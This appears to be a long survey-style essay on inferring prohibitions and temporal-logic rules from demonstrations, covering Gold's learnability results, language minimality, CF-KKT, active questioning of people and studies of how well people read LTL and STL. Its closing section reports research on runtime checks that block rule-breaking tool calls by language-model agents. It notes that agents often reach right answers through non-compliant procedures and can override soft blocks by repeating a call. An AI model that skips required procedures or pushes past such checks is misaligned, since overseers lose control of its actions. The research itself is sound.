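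For a fair comparison, suppose a reward learner starts with the same assumptions, that the cook wants to walk as little as possible and must visit both places, and has a memory of whether the cook has been to the sink. The only unknown is the penalty P for reaching the hatch first. The second demonstration shows that the cook preferred 7 metres to 5 metres plus P, so P is more than 2. An efficient cook starting from the same point would behave the same way whether P was 3 or 3,000. The rule learner has no such uncertainty because its hypothesis class allows only an infinite penalty. The designer assumed this rather than inferring it from the demonstration, though it may well be a sensible assumption for hygiene.

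### When the demonstrator's biases are unknown

Every result so far assumes a known model of how demonstrators turn goals into actions, whether perfectly, with a known kind of randomness or within a tolerance of δ. But real people forget, misjudge and procrastinate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how they fall short of it.

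Any policy fits at least three explanations. The person might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they did. They might want the exact opposite and always choose the actions that serve that goal worst. Or they might want nothing and act purely out of habit. Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several theories fit the data, doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate explanations like these are about as simple as the true one, or simpler, since a realistic account of human biases is complicated. A learner therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation.

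Rules have the same problem. A cook with clean hands could be trying to follow the hygiene rule, or trying to break it and failing every time, and both explanations fit equally well. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude the second explanation by assumption, and few people would object.

Milder biases are harder to deal with. Suppose a cook washes their hands after handling meat in 80% of runs. The cook may have a strict rule but sometimes forget it, in which case a machine should wash every time. Or the cook might mildly prefer clean hands and skip the wash when the kitchen is busy, in which case a machine that always washed would do so more often than the cook wants. Further recordings could show whether the lapses come on busy days, but this may not settle the question, because forgetful people also forget more when they are busy.

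## Learning prohibitions from permitted behaviour alone

A cook who follows the hygiene rule never serves with dirty hands, so the demonstrations contain no example of what the rule forbids. Runs that break the rule would help, but they can be dangerous to collect. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, mention medical devices and self-driving cars, where a failed run may mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian.

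When all the demonstrations show permitted behaviour, two useless rules always fit them. One allows every trace, and the other allows only the traces demonstrated. Suppose the cook demonstrates r w s, n s n and w s n. Of the other 61 three-step traces, nine break the hygiene rule and 52 are harmless, but the demonstrations don't show which are which.

### Gold's argument

In 1967, E. Mark Gold analysed the same problem for languages, partly to understand how children learn to speak. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys his model and the research that followed. Gold's model carries over to temporal rules because he treats a language as a set of strings, and a specification is a set of traces.

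The learner receives one permitted trace after another and guesses a rule after each. The traces can come in any order, with repeats, but every permitted trace has to appear eventually. The learner succeeds on a rule if its guesses settle on that rule for good, whatever order the traces come in. It doesn't have to detect that its guesses have settled.

Learning a single rule in this sense is trivial, because a learner that always guesses that rule will succeed. The hard part is finding one learner that succeeds on every rule in a hypothesis class.

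A kitchen might limit the number of servings in a run. The candidate rules are "at most one serving", "at most two", and so on for every whole number. A learner that always guesses the largest number of servings it has seen so far will eventually be right. If "no limit" is added as a candidate, no learner can succeed on the larger class. Johnson (2004) gives the general argument in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, and it applies to the kitchen as follows.

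1. Pick any learner. Show it traces with at most one serving until it settles on "at most one". If it never does, keep going forever, and it has failed on that rule.
2. Once it has settled, start including traces with two servings, until it settles on "at most two". The earlier traces are permitted under this rule too, so the sequence is still a fair presentation of it.
3. Carry on with three servings, four servings and so on, making sure that no permitted trace is left out for good.
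4. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, stay at that stage forever. The learner then fails on that stage's rule. This also catches a learner that jumps to "no limit", because none of the later traces contradicts that guess.
5. If the learner never gets stuck, the sequence eventually contains every possible trace, so it is a presentation of "no limit". But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles.

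The argument applies to every learner. Johnson points out that several critics of the theorem missed this. They proposed learners that prefer simpler rules, or that treat the continued absence of something as evidence against it, but each of these learners also fails on at least one rule in the class.

Each limit on servings can be written as an LTLf formula ("at most one" is ¬F(s ∧ X F s)), so no learner can succeed on the class of all LTLf formulas either. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) repeats the usual statement of the theorem, that a class cannot be learned if it contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

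### Angluin's condition

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes this result does not apply to. Every rule in the class needs a *telltale*, a finite set of traces that the rule permits and that no stricter rule in the class permits in full. A stricter rule permits only some of the same traces. For "at most three servings", the single trace s s s is a telltale, since every stricter limit forbids it. "No limit" has no telltale, because any finite set of traces has some largest number of servings, m, and the stricter rule "at most m" permits the whole set.

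Lange and colleagues explain that telltales are enough for learning if a program can list their members. The learner checks the candidate rules in a fixed order and guesses the first one that permits every trace seen so far and whose telltale members listed so far have all appeared. If it settled on a wrong rule, that rule would have to permit everything the true rule permits, because otherwise some trace would eventually contradict it. The true rule would therefore be stricter. It would also permit the wrong rule's whole telltale, because every member would have appeared among the traces, which all come from the true rule. This is impossible, because by definition no stricter rule permits the whole telltale.

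The proof depends on the fact that permitted traces will eventually contradict a guess that is too strict, but never one that is too permissive. Lange and colleagues add that for some learnable classes, every successful learner has to make guesses that are too permissive along the way. That may not matter much for a linguist, but a robot that acts on such a guess could do harm before it reaches the right one.

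### Why a size limit is not enough

The theorem does not rule out learning the hygiene rule if formulas are limited to, say, ten nodes. With a fixed set of propositions, a size limit leaves only finitely many different rules, and every rule in a finite class has a telltale. For each stricter rule in the class, the telltale includes a trace that the stricter rule forbids and the true rule permits.

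In practice, people don't demonstrate everything they consider permitted. Suppose there are only two candidates, the hygiene rule and a stricter "wash-first rule", which also forbids serving before the first wash of the run. The trace n s n is a telltale for the hygiene rule, and it is certain to appear in Gold's model. But a cook who always washes on arrival never produces it.

Gold's model also sets no deadline. Johnson shows that a learner with a deadline can fail even when choosing between only two rules. If the learner must be right after 100 traces and the rules overlap, all 100 traces may satisfy both.

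Johnson concludes that the theorem has little significance for how children learn language, because it requires learners to succeed on every possible sequence, however abnormal, and children don't grow up in such conditions. This is a fair objection to using the theorem in psychology. But learning from demonstration is usually harder in one way than any case in Gold's model, because it lacks the model's guarantee that every permitted trace will eventually appear.

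### Language minimality

A learner that must return a rule can combine a size limit with a preference for strict rules. The size limit excludes the rule that permits only the demonstrated traces, because it takes a huge formula, and the preference for strictness excludes the rule that permits everything. Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed this combination for automata in 2018, and Roy and colleagues extended it to LTLf. They look for a *language-minimal* formula, which has at most n nodes and accepts all the examples, while no other formula that meets both conditions accepts only a proper subset of the traces it accepts. The learner returns one such formula, though there may be several, since two rules can each permit something the other forbids.

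Their faster algorithm uses the solver-based search of Neider and Gavran, and makes up its own rejected traces.

1. Start with "true" as the current formula and an empty list of traces to reject.
2. Ask the solver for a formula with at most n nodes that accepts all the examples, rejects every trace on the list, and rejects at least one trace that the current formula accepts.
3. If the new formula accepts nothing that the current one rejects, it is strictly stricter, so make it the current formula. Otherwise, find a trace that the new formula accepts and the current one rejects, and add it to the list. Any formula stricter than the current one would reject that trace anyway, so the search loses nothing.
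4. Repeat until the solver finds no such formula, then return the current one.

Roy and colleagues prove that the result is language-minimal. Therefore, if the true rule has at most n nodes and every permitted trace eventually appears, the learner ends up with the true rule. By then, the examples have eliminated every candidate that forbids a permitted trace, so the true rule is the strictest one left.

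The guarantee, however, depends on how long a separating trace the solver may look for in step 2. The safe limit is 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, a number with 617 digits for n = 10. Roy and colleagues used a limit of 8 steps in their experiments, so the guarantee does not cover their results.

They generated 10,000 permitted traces from each of 12 common LTL patterns, such as "never x₀" and "x₀ never happens after x₁", and limited learned formulas to ten nodes. In five of the 12 cases, the learned formula was at least as strict as the true one. In the other seven, it accepted some trace that the true formula forbids, despite the preference for strictness. A simpler algorithm, which relies only on made-up traces, learned a strict enough formula in three of the 12 cases. Part of the difficulty is that two of the patterns, as written, have more than ten nodes. Still, the task was easier than learning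 from a human demonstrator, because the traces were large samples from known formulas and contained no habits or mistakes.

A second test used 10,000 recordings of a simulated drone. One learned formula means "either the drone always glides or it never does", and another means "a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll". Gaglione and colleagues report that the recordings came in three groups meant to represent different strategies, but that the learned formulas described the whole dataset. The formulas are short and readable as descriptions but would be odd as prohibitions, since the first would forbid a drone from cutting its engine in mid-flight.

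Language minimality forbids too much whenever the demonstrator has a habit that fits within the size limit. The hygiene rule has seven nodes. The wash-first rule needs only one more, because it reuses the part of the formula that forbids serving until a wash:

$$(\neg s\ \mathrm{W}\ w)\ \wedge\ G\big(r\rightarrow(\neg s\ \mathrm{W}\ w)\big)$$

With a limit of eight nodes, a learner given demonstrations from the cook who always washes on arrival cannot return the hygiene rule, because the wash-first rule also fits and is stricter. With a limit of seven, it could return the hygiene rule. But someone looking for an unknown rule doesn't know its size in advance, and each node added to the limit allows more rules that fit the demonstrations only by coincidence.

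### Substitutes for failed runs

Other methods fill the gap with different assumptions about what a demonstrator would have done. For numerical limits, a learner can choose the tightest limit that fits the demonstrations, as TeLEx does. For the washes of 18, 22 and 25 seconds in the earlier example, the tightest minimum is 18 seconds. This is right if the cook sometimes washes for no longer than necessary. Otherwise, the real minimum is lower and may be 10 seconds.

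Some methods for robots take their negative examples from the edge of the data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes two of these. ROCBF treats states on the boundary of the demonstrated region as unsafe. iDBF trains a policy to imitate the expert, picks actions that the policy would rarely choose, and treats the states they lead to as unsafe. Both methods can therefore label safe states as unsafe just because they are unfamiliar.

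Yang and Sibai start with a controller that pursues the goal but ignores safety. They modify it to avoid whatever the learner currently considers unsafe, then mark the states that it visits and the expert does not. Their method did better than both competing methods in four simulated environments. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the learned ban becomes too wide if the expert leaves the controller's path for some reason other than safety.

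| Substitute for failed runs | What the learner tends to forbid | What it assumes about the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Language minimality | whatever a short formula can exclude | shows every kind of permitted run |
| Tightness | values beyond the most extreme ones shown | sometimes goes right up to the limit |
| Edge of the data | unfamiliar states or unusual actions | covers the whole permitted region |
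| Improbability under random action | things a random agent would often do | has no other reason to avoid them |
| Forgone reward | things that would have earned more | pursues the known reward competently |

The last two are less likely than the others to forbid something just because it is missing, because they account for how likely it was to appear if allowed. The two can give very different results. Suppose a forbidden shortcut takes five particular moves in a row, with four actions available at each step. A random agent would find it about once in 1,000 attempts, so by that standard a demonstrator who never uses it provides almost no evidence of a ban. If an unconstrained reward-seeker would take it 90% of the time, each demonstration without the shortcut multiplies the odds of a ban by ten.

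### Rare dangers and weak temptations

Some prohibitions are hard to learn even with a good model of the demonstrator, because they have almost no effect on behaviour. Suppose that oil catches fire in one run in 1,000, and that a cook who didn't know the rule "never pour water on burning oil" would pour water on it, which makes the fire explode. That cook would still keep the rule in 999 runs out of 1,000, so q = 0.999, and each demonstration that keeps the rule adds only ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001 to its log-likelihood.

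After 3,000 demonstrations, the total gain in log-likelihood is 3, which makes the demonstrations about 20 times as likely under the rule as without it. Someone with no such rule would still get through 3,000 runs without breaking it about 5% of the time. If each constraint carries a penalty of 1, as in one version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, it would take about 1,000 demonstrations to offset the penalty for adding this rule. The severity of the explosion doesn't affect any of these numbers, because the likelihood depends only on how often people without the rule would break it, and the worst accidents are often rare.

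A better score would not help, because the evidence is missing from the data. This is true even of language minimality, which ignores frequencies and could forbid pouring water on burning oil after a handful of runs. If none of those runs includes a fire, they equally justify forbidding the cook to put a lid on the pan, which is the right response. The learner could find out which action is allowed by asking the cook one question.

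Bans on things that nobody is tempted to do are just as hard to detect. In the three-route example, five trips provided strong evidence of a ban on the best route and almost none of a ban on the worst. The evidence weakens quickly as a route gets less attractive. If a route is worth 10 less than the only alternative, an unconstrained driver in the maximum-entropy model uses it about once in 22,000 trips, so adding 1 to the log-likelihood of a ban takes about 22,000 trips. Missing such a ban does no harm as long as the route stays unattractive.

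### Made-up violations that earn more reward

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) applies the forgone-reward idea without letting a robot try anything unsafe. Its method, CF-KKT, is given the reward and compliant demonstrations, but not the constraint or a model of how the robot's body responds to commands.

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
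2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and make 64 variants by adding random changes to the expert's actions. Use the network to predict where each variant leads.
3. Add up the predicted reward of each variant, plus an estimate of how much more the robot could earn from the state it ends in. Do the same for the expert's own actions.
4. Keep the variants that score higher than the expert, and train a second network, which represents the constraint, to mark them as forbidden.
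5. Train the constraint network on the demonstrations too. It must mark them as permitted, and it should explain, through the KKT conditions, why the expert did not make small changes that would have earned more.

The paper justifies step 4 by proving that if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact, every variant that scores higher must break the constraint somewhere. Step 3 must estimate future reward because a variant could otherwise look good by collecting reward quickly, even if it ended in a state that offered little further reward.

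None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so the paper compared the selected variants with the true constraints. On five simulated walking and running tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected variants broke the constraint at some point. The long stretches were important. In one task, a robot called HalfCheetah had to avoid crossing a barrier behind it. None of its selected variants had crossed the barrier after one step, but 83% were beyond it at the last step.

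The first experiments with neural constraints used four small mazes with forbidden regions. The paper measured the area shared by the learned and true regions as a fraction of the area covered by either. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main rival, ICSDICE, which also received data that could include violations. However, the test counted the highest-scoring 15% of points as forbidden for every method, so it measured how well each method could locate the forbidden regions, but not whether it could determine how much of the maze to forbid.

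CF-KKT led to fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five walking and running tasks. The reduction ranged from 35% for HalfCheetah (from 83 violating steps per 1,000 to 54) to 97% for a four-legged robot with a speed limit (from 88 to 3). Results varied a lot between training runs, especially on the harder tasks. The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the robots' policies afterwards, the paper used 200,000 recorded steps that included violations, and removed the steps that the learned constraint marked as forbidden.

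The paper then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows the share of those 200,000 steps that each learned constraint permits.

| Task | True constraint | Better-scoring variants only | Demonstrations only | Full CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot, limit on joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
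| Hopping robot, limit on foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, barrier behind it | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Two-legged robot, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

A network trained only on made-up violations forbids everything, while one trained only on demonstrations usually permits too much. Training on both brings the network much closer to the true rule, but the full method still forbids too much in all five tasks.

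A learned constraint can permit roughly the right share of steps but still permit the wrong ones. For the hopping robot, a randomly chosen forbidden step gets a worse score than a randomly chosen permitted one only 60% of the time, and for the task that limits joint speeds, 62%. Guessing would give 50%. In both tasks the reward is mostly for forward speed, and the constraint concerns joints that are not part of the reward. The other three tasks constrain speed or position, the reward encourages breaking those constraints more directly, and the figures are between 71% and 99%. This fits the argument about temptation, though five tasks are too few to prove it. In all five, the reward gives the robot some reason to break the constraint, so the case where it gives none is untested.

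The method also depends on knowing the reward. When an ordinary learned approximation replaced the known reward, violations rose in all five tasks, in one of them from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Like most of its predecessors, CF-KKT learns constraints on single moments, not on history.

### Forbidding too much and forbidding too little

Two errors of similar size can have very different consequences. In another experiment in the CF-KKT paper, a robot had to stay in front of a barrier at position −3, and the learner had to estimate that position. A version of the KKT method estimated −2.05, and ICSDICE estimated −3.99. The first estimate keeps the robot out of some safe space, while the second lets it walk through the barrier.

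Whether to enforce a doubtful ban can depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that an unnecessary wash takes one minute and that serving with dirty hands does as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes. If the machine would otherwise break the rule in every run, enforcing it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the rule is real is above 1 in 1,001. With these numbers, it is sensible for a machine to copy the cook's habit of always washing first, even if it has misunderstood the rule.

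Angluin's condition supports the same conclusion. A single permitted trace that violates a ban shows that the ban is too strict, but permitted traces can never show that a rule is too permissive. A learner that gets only permitted traces should therefore start with strict rules and loosen them as the data come in. Subramanian and colleagues' method does this with its confidence level. People are also more likely to notice when a robot refuses to do something than to notice that it would do something terrible in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

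But this argument applies to only one ban at a time. Obeying one doubtful ban may be worth a minute's delay, but a cook who obeys a thousand of them will never serve dinner. Forbidding more is also not always safer, as the example of the lid on the burning pan shows. In the CF-KKT experiments, the networks that forbade everything left two of the robots practically motionless, with no violations. But the four-legged robot with a limit on joint speeds exceeded that limit in 163 steps out of 1,000, compared with 15 under the full method, and earned about a ninth as much reward. This is probably because the learned constraint had removed every recorded step from the robot's training data, leaving it no examples of good behaviour to learn from.

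### Acting without identifying the rule

A machine may not need to know exactly where the boundary between permitted and prohibited behaviour is. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the goal of Gold's model. Their learner also receives one permitted string after another, but it doesn't have to identify the language, only to keep producing new strings from that language after some finite time. They proved that one learner can do this for any countable list of infinite languages, including lists on which Gold's learner must fail.

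The limit on servings shows why producing permitted runs is easier than identifying the rule. After seeing runs with up to five servings, a machine can produce a new run with five servings and a few more idle steps. That run is permitted whether the limit is five, 50 or nonexistent, so the machine can keep working without ever learning which is true.

The proof sets no limit on how long it takes before the learner produces only permitted strings, and like Gold's model it assumes that every permitted string eventually appears. It also lets the learner choose what to produce. But a cook with six guests has to know whether a sixth serving is allowed, and a health inspector needs the rule itself to judge other people's runs.

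## Asking people for the evidence that demonstrations lack

If a cook always washes on arrival, one answer from the cook could settle whether this is required. A learner can ask whether a particular trace is acceptable, request a new demonstration under chosen conditions, or let the person state a rule outright. How well this works depends on what people can answer reliably, and they seem to be better at judging examples than at judging formulas.

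### Traces on which two rules disagree

Roy and Huang's method starts from a few traces that a person has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It lists every LTLf formula up to a chosen size that agrees with all the labels, then shortens the list.

1. Take one of the smallest formulas on the list as the current hypothesis.
2. Pick a rival from the list and look for a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects.
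3. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, show the trace to the person and ask whether it is acceptable. Delete every formula that disagrees with the answer. If this deletes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.
5. Stop when no rivals are left.

Any answer the person gives in step 4 eliminates at least one formula. To find the trace in step 2, the program first checks a pool of short traces. If none of them helps, it searches longer traces in order of length, tracking what each formula still requires after each event.

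Suppose the kitchen learner has seen r w s and w s n, and four rules remain: "wash at some point", the hygiene rule, the wash-first rule (which also forbids serving before the first wash), and "after serving, no washing until raw meat".

| Hypothesis | Rival | Trace shown | Cook's answer | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wash at some point | after serving, no washing until raw meat | r | acceptable | wash at some point |
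| after serving, no washing until raw meat | wash-first rule | s | acceptable | wash-first rule |
| after serving, no washing until raw meat | hygiene rule | r s | unacceptable | after serving, no washing until raw meat |

After three answers, only the hygiene rule remains. The second answer rules out a habit as a rule, which no number of demonstrations from this cook could have done. The third provides a negative example without anyone having to serve a guest with dirty hands.

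Roy and Huang illustrate the method with their delivery robot, which must deliver after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The user first accepts a trace with a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects one in which both happen in the same step. The learner then asks whether something required is missing, and the user replies that the object should be delivered after a pickup. This hint becomes the formula G(pickup → F deliver), which is weaker than the true rule but narrows the search. Later, the learner hypothesizes that a delivery must occur at some step after each pickup. To compare this hypothesis with the true rule, it shows the user a trace with two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejects the trace, so the learner adopts the true rule. The process takes 16 labelled traces, including the first two, compared with 20 without the hint.

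### How many questions it takes

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target rules. Twenty concerned free traces, in which any events can happen in any order, and 16 concerned small simulated worlds, such as a taxi service and a grid of offices. After ten initial labelled traces, the learner needed an average of 6.2 further questions for free traces and 2.5 in the simulated worlds. It found the target rule, or an equivalent one, in all 180 runs.

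These numbers are small because one answer can rule out many formulas. For the largest targets, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. If each answer halved the list, about 22 answers would leave one formula, and these targets took 21 labelled traces on average. The learner needed fewer questions in the simulated worlds, partly because many formulas are equivalent there. In a typical run, it dropped about 300 formulas that classified every feasible trace the same way as its hypothesis.

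Choosing the traces deliberately matters a lot. Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that stops when the three highest-ranked rivals yield no question. Across several ways of ranking the rivals, the shortcut returned 135 wrong rules in the simulated worlds. Checking each of these rules against 60 random runs exposed only three of them. The rules that survived even longer checks gave the wrong verdict on at most 0.2% of random runs. Errors this rare can still be serious, since a missing ban on pouring water on burning oil would also look harmless in a random sample of kitchen runs.

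A hint can be a type of problem, such as "events happen in the wrong order", or a specific requirement, such as the one about deliveries. The learner can use it to decide which rival formulas to compare first, or to search only the formulas that fit it. Restricting the search by type of problem reduced the number of labelled traces by 10% for free traces and by 16% in the simulated worlds. But when the search was restricted this way, an incorrect hint could exclude the true rule, and success fell to 74 of 100 runs for free traces and 43 of 80 in the simulated worlds. Hints that affected only the order of comparison did not cause this drop when they were incorrect, but they barely reduced the number of questions when they were correct.

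The main weakness of these results is that the teacher was a program that had the target formula and never mislabelled a trace. In the method as described, a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the true rule. A person who was right 95% of the time would have only about a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of giving 16 correct answers in a row. Roy and Huang leave human users and unreliable labels to future work. A practical version would probably need to repeat important questions or tolerate some errors, as some specification miners do.

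The learner also had the size of the target formula to within one node. Its language has no weak until operator, so the hygiene rule has to be written as G(r → ((¬s U w) ∨ G ¬s)), which has nine nodes by Roy and Huang's count. One run with a limit of nine nodes generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A laptop can handle that, but not a limit a few nodes higher.

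### Requesting a particular demonstration

People can show some limits more easily than they can judge them from a description. For example, a person may not know how many centimetres a robot arm should keep from a shelf, but can guide the arm past it. The learner must then choose a start and a goal that will make the demonstration informative.

In the earlier example with the sink and the hatch, only the walk that started near the hatch revealed the required order. A learner that could make requests would have asked for a walk starting there.

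*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates this choice for obstacles of unknown shape. The method assumes that the demonstrator takes a smooth, short path, and uses the KKT conditions to find where that path touches an obstacle. It then fits these points with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the obstacle's boundary and the uncertainty at each location.

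1. Draw several plausible boundaries from the model.
2. On each one, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path between them would probably bend around the obstacle there.
4. Request demonstrations for these starts and goals, refit the model and repeat.

The baseline learner chose its starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of sampled locations that each learner correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

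| Simulated robot and obstacle | Chosen requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| wheeled robot, first obstacle set | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| wheeled robot, second obstacle set | 100% | 99.12% |
| wheeled robot, third obstacle set | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The differences between the two learners look small because both did well away from the obstacles. Choosing the requests still reduced the error for the quadcopter from 5.8% to 0.8%, and most of the improvement for the wheeled robot was near the boundaries, where mistakes lead to collisions. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a real robot arm but give no accuracy figure.

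An optimiser produced the simulated demonstrations, so they fit the method's assumptions much better than a person's would. A person could also find the requests awkward to fulfil. The method requires only a 55% estimated probability that a start or goal is safe, and for some points only 30%, so a requested demonstration might begin inside an obstacle.

These constraints concern single positions, but choosing informative conditions would also work for rules about order. It would not help with habits, because the cook who always washes on arrival will do so from any starting point. Only a direct question, or an explicit request to skip the wash, can show that washing is optional.

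### Adding a rule to a demonstration

Sometimes a person knows the rule but cannot demonstrate it. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy taught a PR-2, a two-armed robot, to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The demonstrators controlled the robot remotely with virtual-reality controllers and found it hard to hold the cup steady or to see how far it was from the container. They often tipped the cup too early. A learner inferring the rule from these demonstrations would have had to treat much of the data as mistakes.

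Innes and Ramamoorthy instead added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container" as an LTL formula. Their network learns a movement by minimising the sum of the average squared distance from the demonstrated movement and a constraint loss, which is similar to a satisfaction margin but falls to zero once the movement meets the rule. For pouring, the added rule reduced the constraint loss from 0.083 to 0.004, while the distance from the demonstration rose from 0.003 to 0.029. The robot removed some of the wobble, but it also moved the cup towards the container earlier, so the rule no longer applied when it tipped the cup. This complies with the rule, though perhaps not in the way the person intended.

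The approach doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule, because training can allow some violation if that keeps the network closer to the demonstration. In tests on simulated curves, the constraint loss for avoiding an obstacle fell from 0.0695 to 0.0003, but for a speed limit it fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. Innes and Ramamoorthy also trained the network on the small changes to the starting conditions that were most likely to make it break the rule. On new inputs, this reduced the loss for staying within fixed bounds by a factor of ten, but made little difference to the loss for the speed limit.

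The researchers wrote these formulas themselves. They suggest that users could eventually state rules in ordinary language and a program could translate them into formulas. Someone would then have to check the translation.

### Whether people can read a temporal rule

The fourth premise of the case for rules was that people can read and check them. Papers on learned rules often assume this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system easier for people to understand. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

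In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied people who already knew some logic, including students in an applied logic course and researchers with experience of LTL. Participants translated English into LTL, translated LTL into English, and judged whether particular traces satisfied particular formulas. Translating from English into LTL produced by far the most errors. Participants misunderstood "eventually" and "until", left out operators, or added ones that didn't belong.

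Some correct answers also showed signs of misunderstanding. Greenman and colleagues give the example (x U y) ∧ F y, in which F y is unnecessary because "until" already guarantees that y will happen. Someone who adds it may think "until" means weak until, a mistake that would change the meaning of the kitchen rule.

Siu and colleagues tested something closer to what a person would have to do with a learned rule. Of their 62 participants, 13 said they were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics. For each of 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, participants saw an STL specification for the blue team and judged whether every plan that met it would win the game. They could answer "yes", "no, because no plan can meet it" or "no, because blue could still lose".

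On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would have given about 33%. Since half of the specifications were valid, always answering "yes" would have given about 50%.

Participants usually approved valid specifications, but they also usually approved ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the worst kind of error in a safety check. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found a winning plan, when they needed to look for a losing one.

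Specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation for their mistakes. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were equally confident whether their answers were right or wrong.

One study of an unfamiliar game doesn't show that engineers would do as badly with their own systems, and practice at finding loopholes might help. But *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that tried to improve people's checking through active learning, gives little encouragement.

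Judging a single trace seems to be easier than checking a whole specification. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues and found that participants in that earlier study matched traces to formulas more accurately than participants in their own study checked specifications. The comparison is rough, because the earlier participants had more training and chose between two answers instead of three. Even for them, recognising that a trace broke a formula was harder than recognising that it satisfied one.

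Prasad, Austen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their tool, pick, takes several candidate expressions, which may be LTL formulas, and generates scenarios on which they differ. Users rate the scenarios until their ratings identify the candidate they want. In experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the candidates, and it also helped them notice when none of the candidates was right. This supports the approach of Roy and Huang, whose teacher never has to read a formula.

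None of these experiments included learned rewards, so they don't show whether people would find a reward easier or harder to check than a rule. In theory, rewards may be hard to check because potential shaping can make their numbers misleading even to a careful reader. But the practical remedy is the same as for rules, which is to ask people to compare two traces and say which they prefer, without showing them the reward.

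### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Temporal rules are now also used for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a database or issue a refund. The log of these calls is already a sequence of named events, which removes much of the difficult work of labelling raw data.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules to score, restrict and train agents. Each rule has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is the weight of the rules it kept divided by the total weight. If three rules have weights of 2, 1 and 1 and the agent breaks one of the lighter ones, it scores 0.75. The system can also check each call before it happens and block any that would break a rule. This works for prohibitions, but checking an obligation such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation" has to wait until the run ends.

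Seven models were tested on procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. They often reached correct answers through incorrect procedures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls.

One version of enforcement blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the agent override the block by repeating the call. This raised the average compliance scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the other two. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations. Three models then scored lower on compliance than with no enforcement, because they lost the chance to recover.

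For training, Elkoussy and Perez turned the rules back into a reward. Half of it was the compliance score, a quarter was for a correct answer and a quarter for similarity to a reference trace. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 examples. On procedures absent from the training data, its accuracy rose from 8% to 46% and its compliance score from 0.63 to 0.80. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the reward's other two parts. Someone also had to choose the weights, so this use of rules brings back the problem of scale that intersecting them avoids.

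In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concentrate on restricting agents. Their system, Agent-C, adds each proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether the result could still be completed without breaking a rule. If not, the language model has to generate a different call. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, this raised compliance to 100% for two leading models of 2025, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The share of tasks that the agents completed while following the policy rose by three to five percentage points.

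### Where the agents' rules come from

Neither project learned its rules from human behaviour. In the AgentLTL benchmark, a program carried out each procedure correctly, and Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules from the resulting trace. For real use, they expect experts to write the rules, but they do not examine what happens when experts make mistakes. For Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues translated the shop's and the airline's written policies into formal rules themselves, and they report that leading language models can also do this translation.

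It makes sense to use written policies when they exist, because then nobody has to infer prohibitions from what staff avoid doing. Demonstrations could still add unwritten conventions. Logs of human staff handling refunds would be a natural place to look for these, although the logs would also contain habits that aren't rules.

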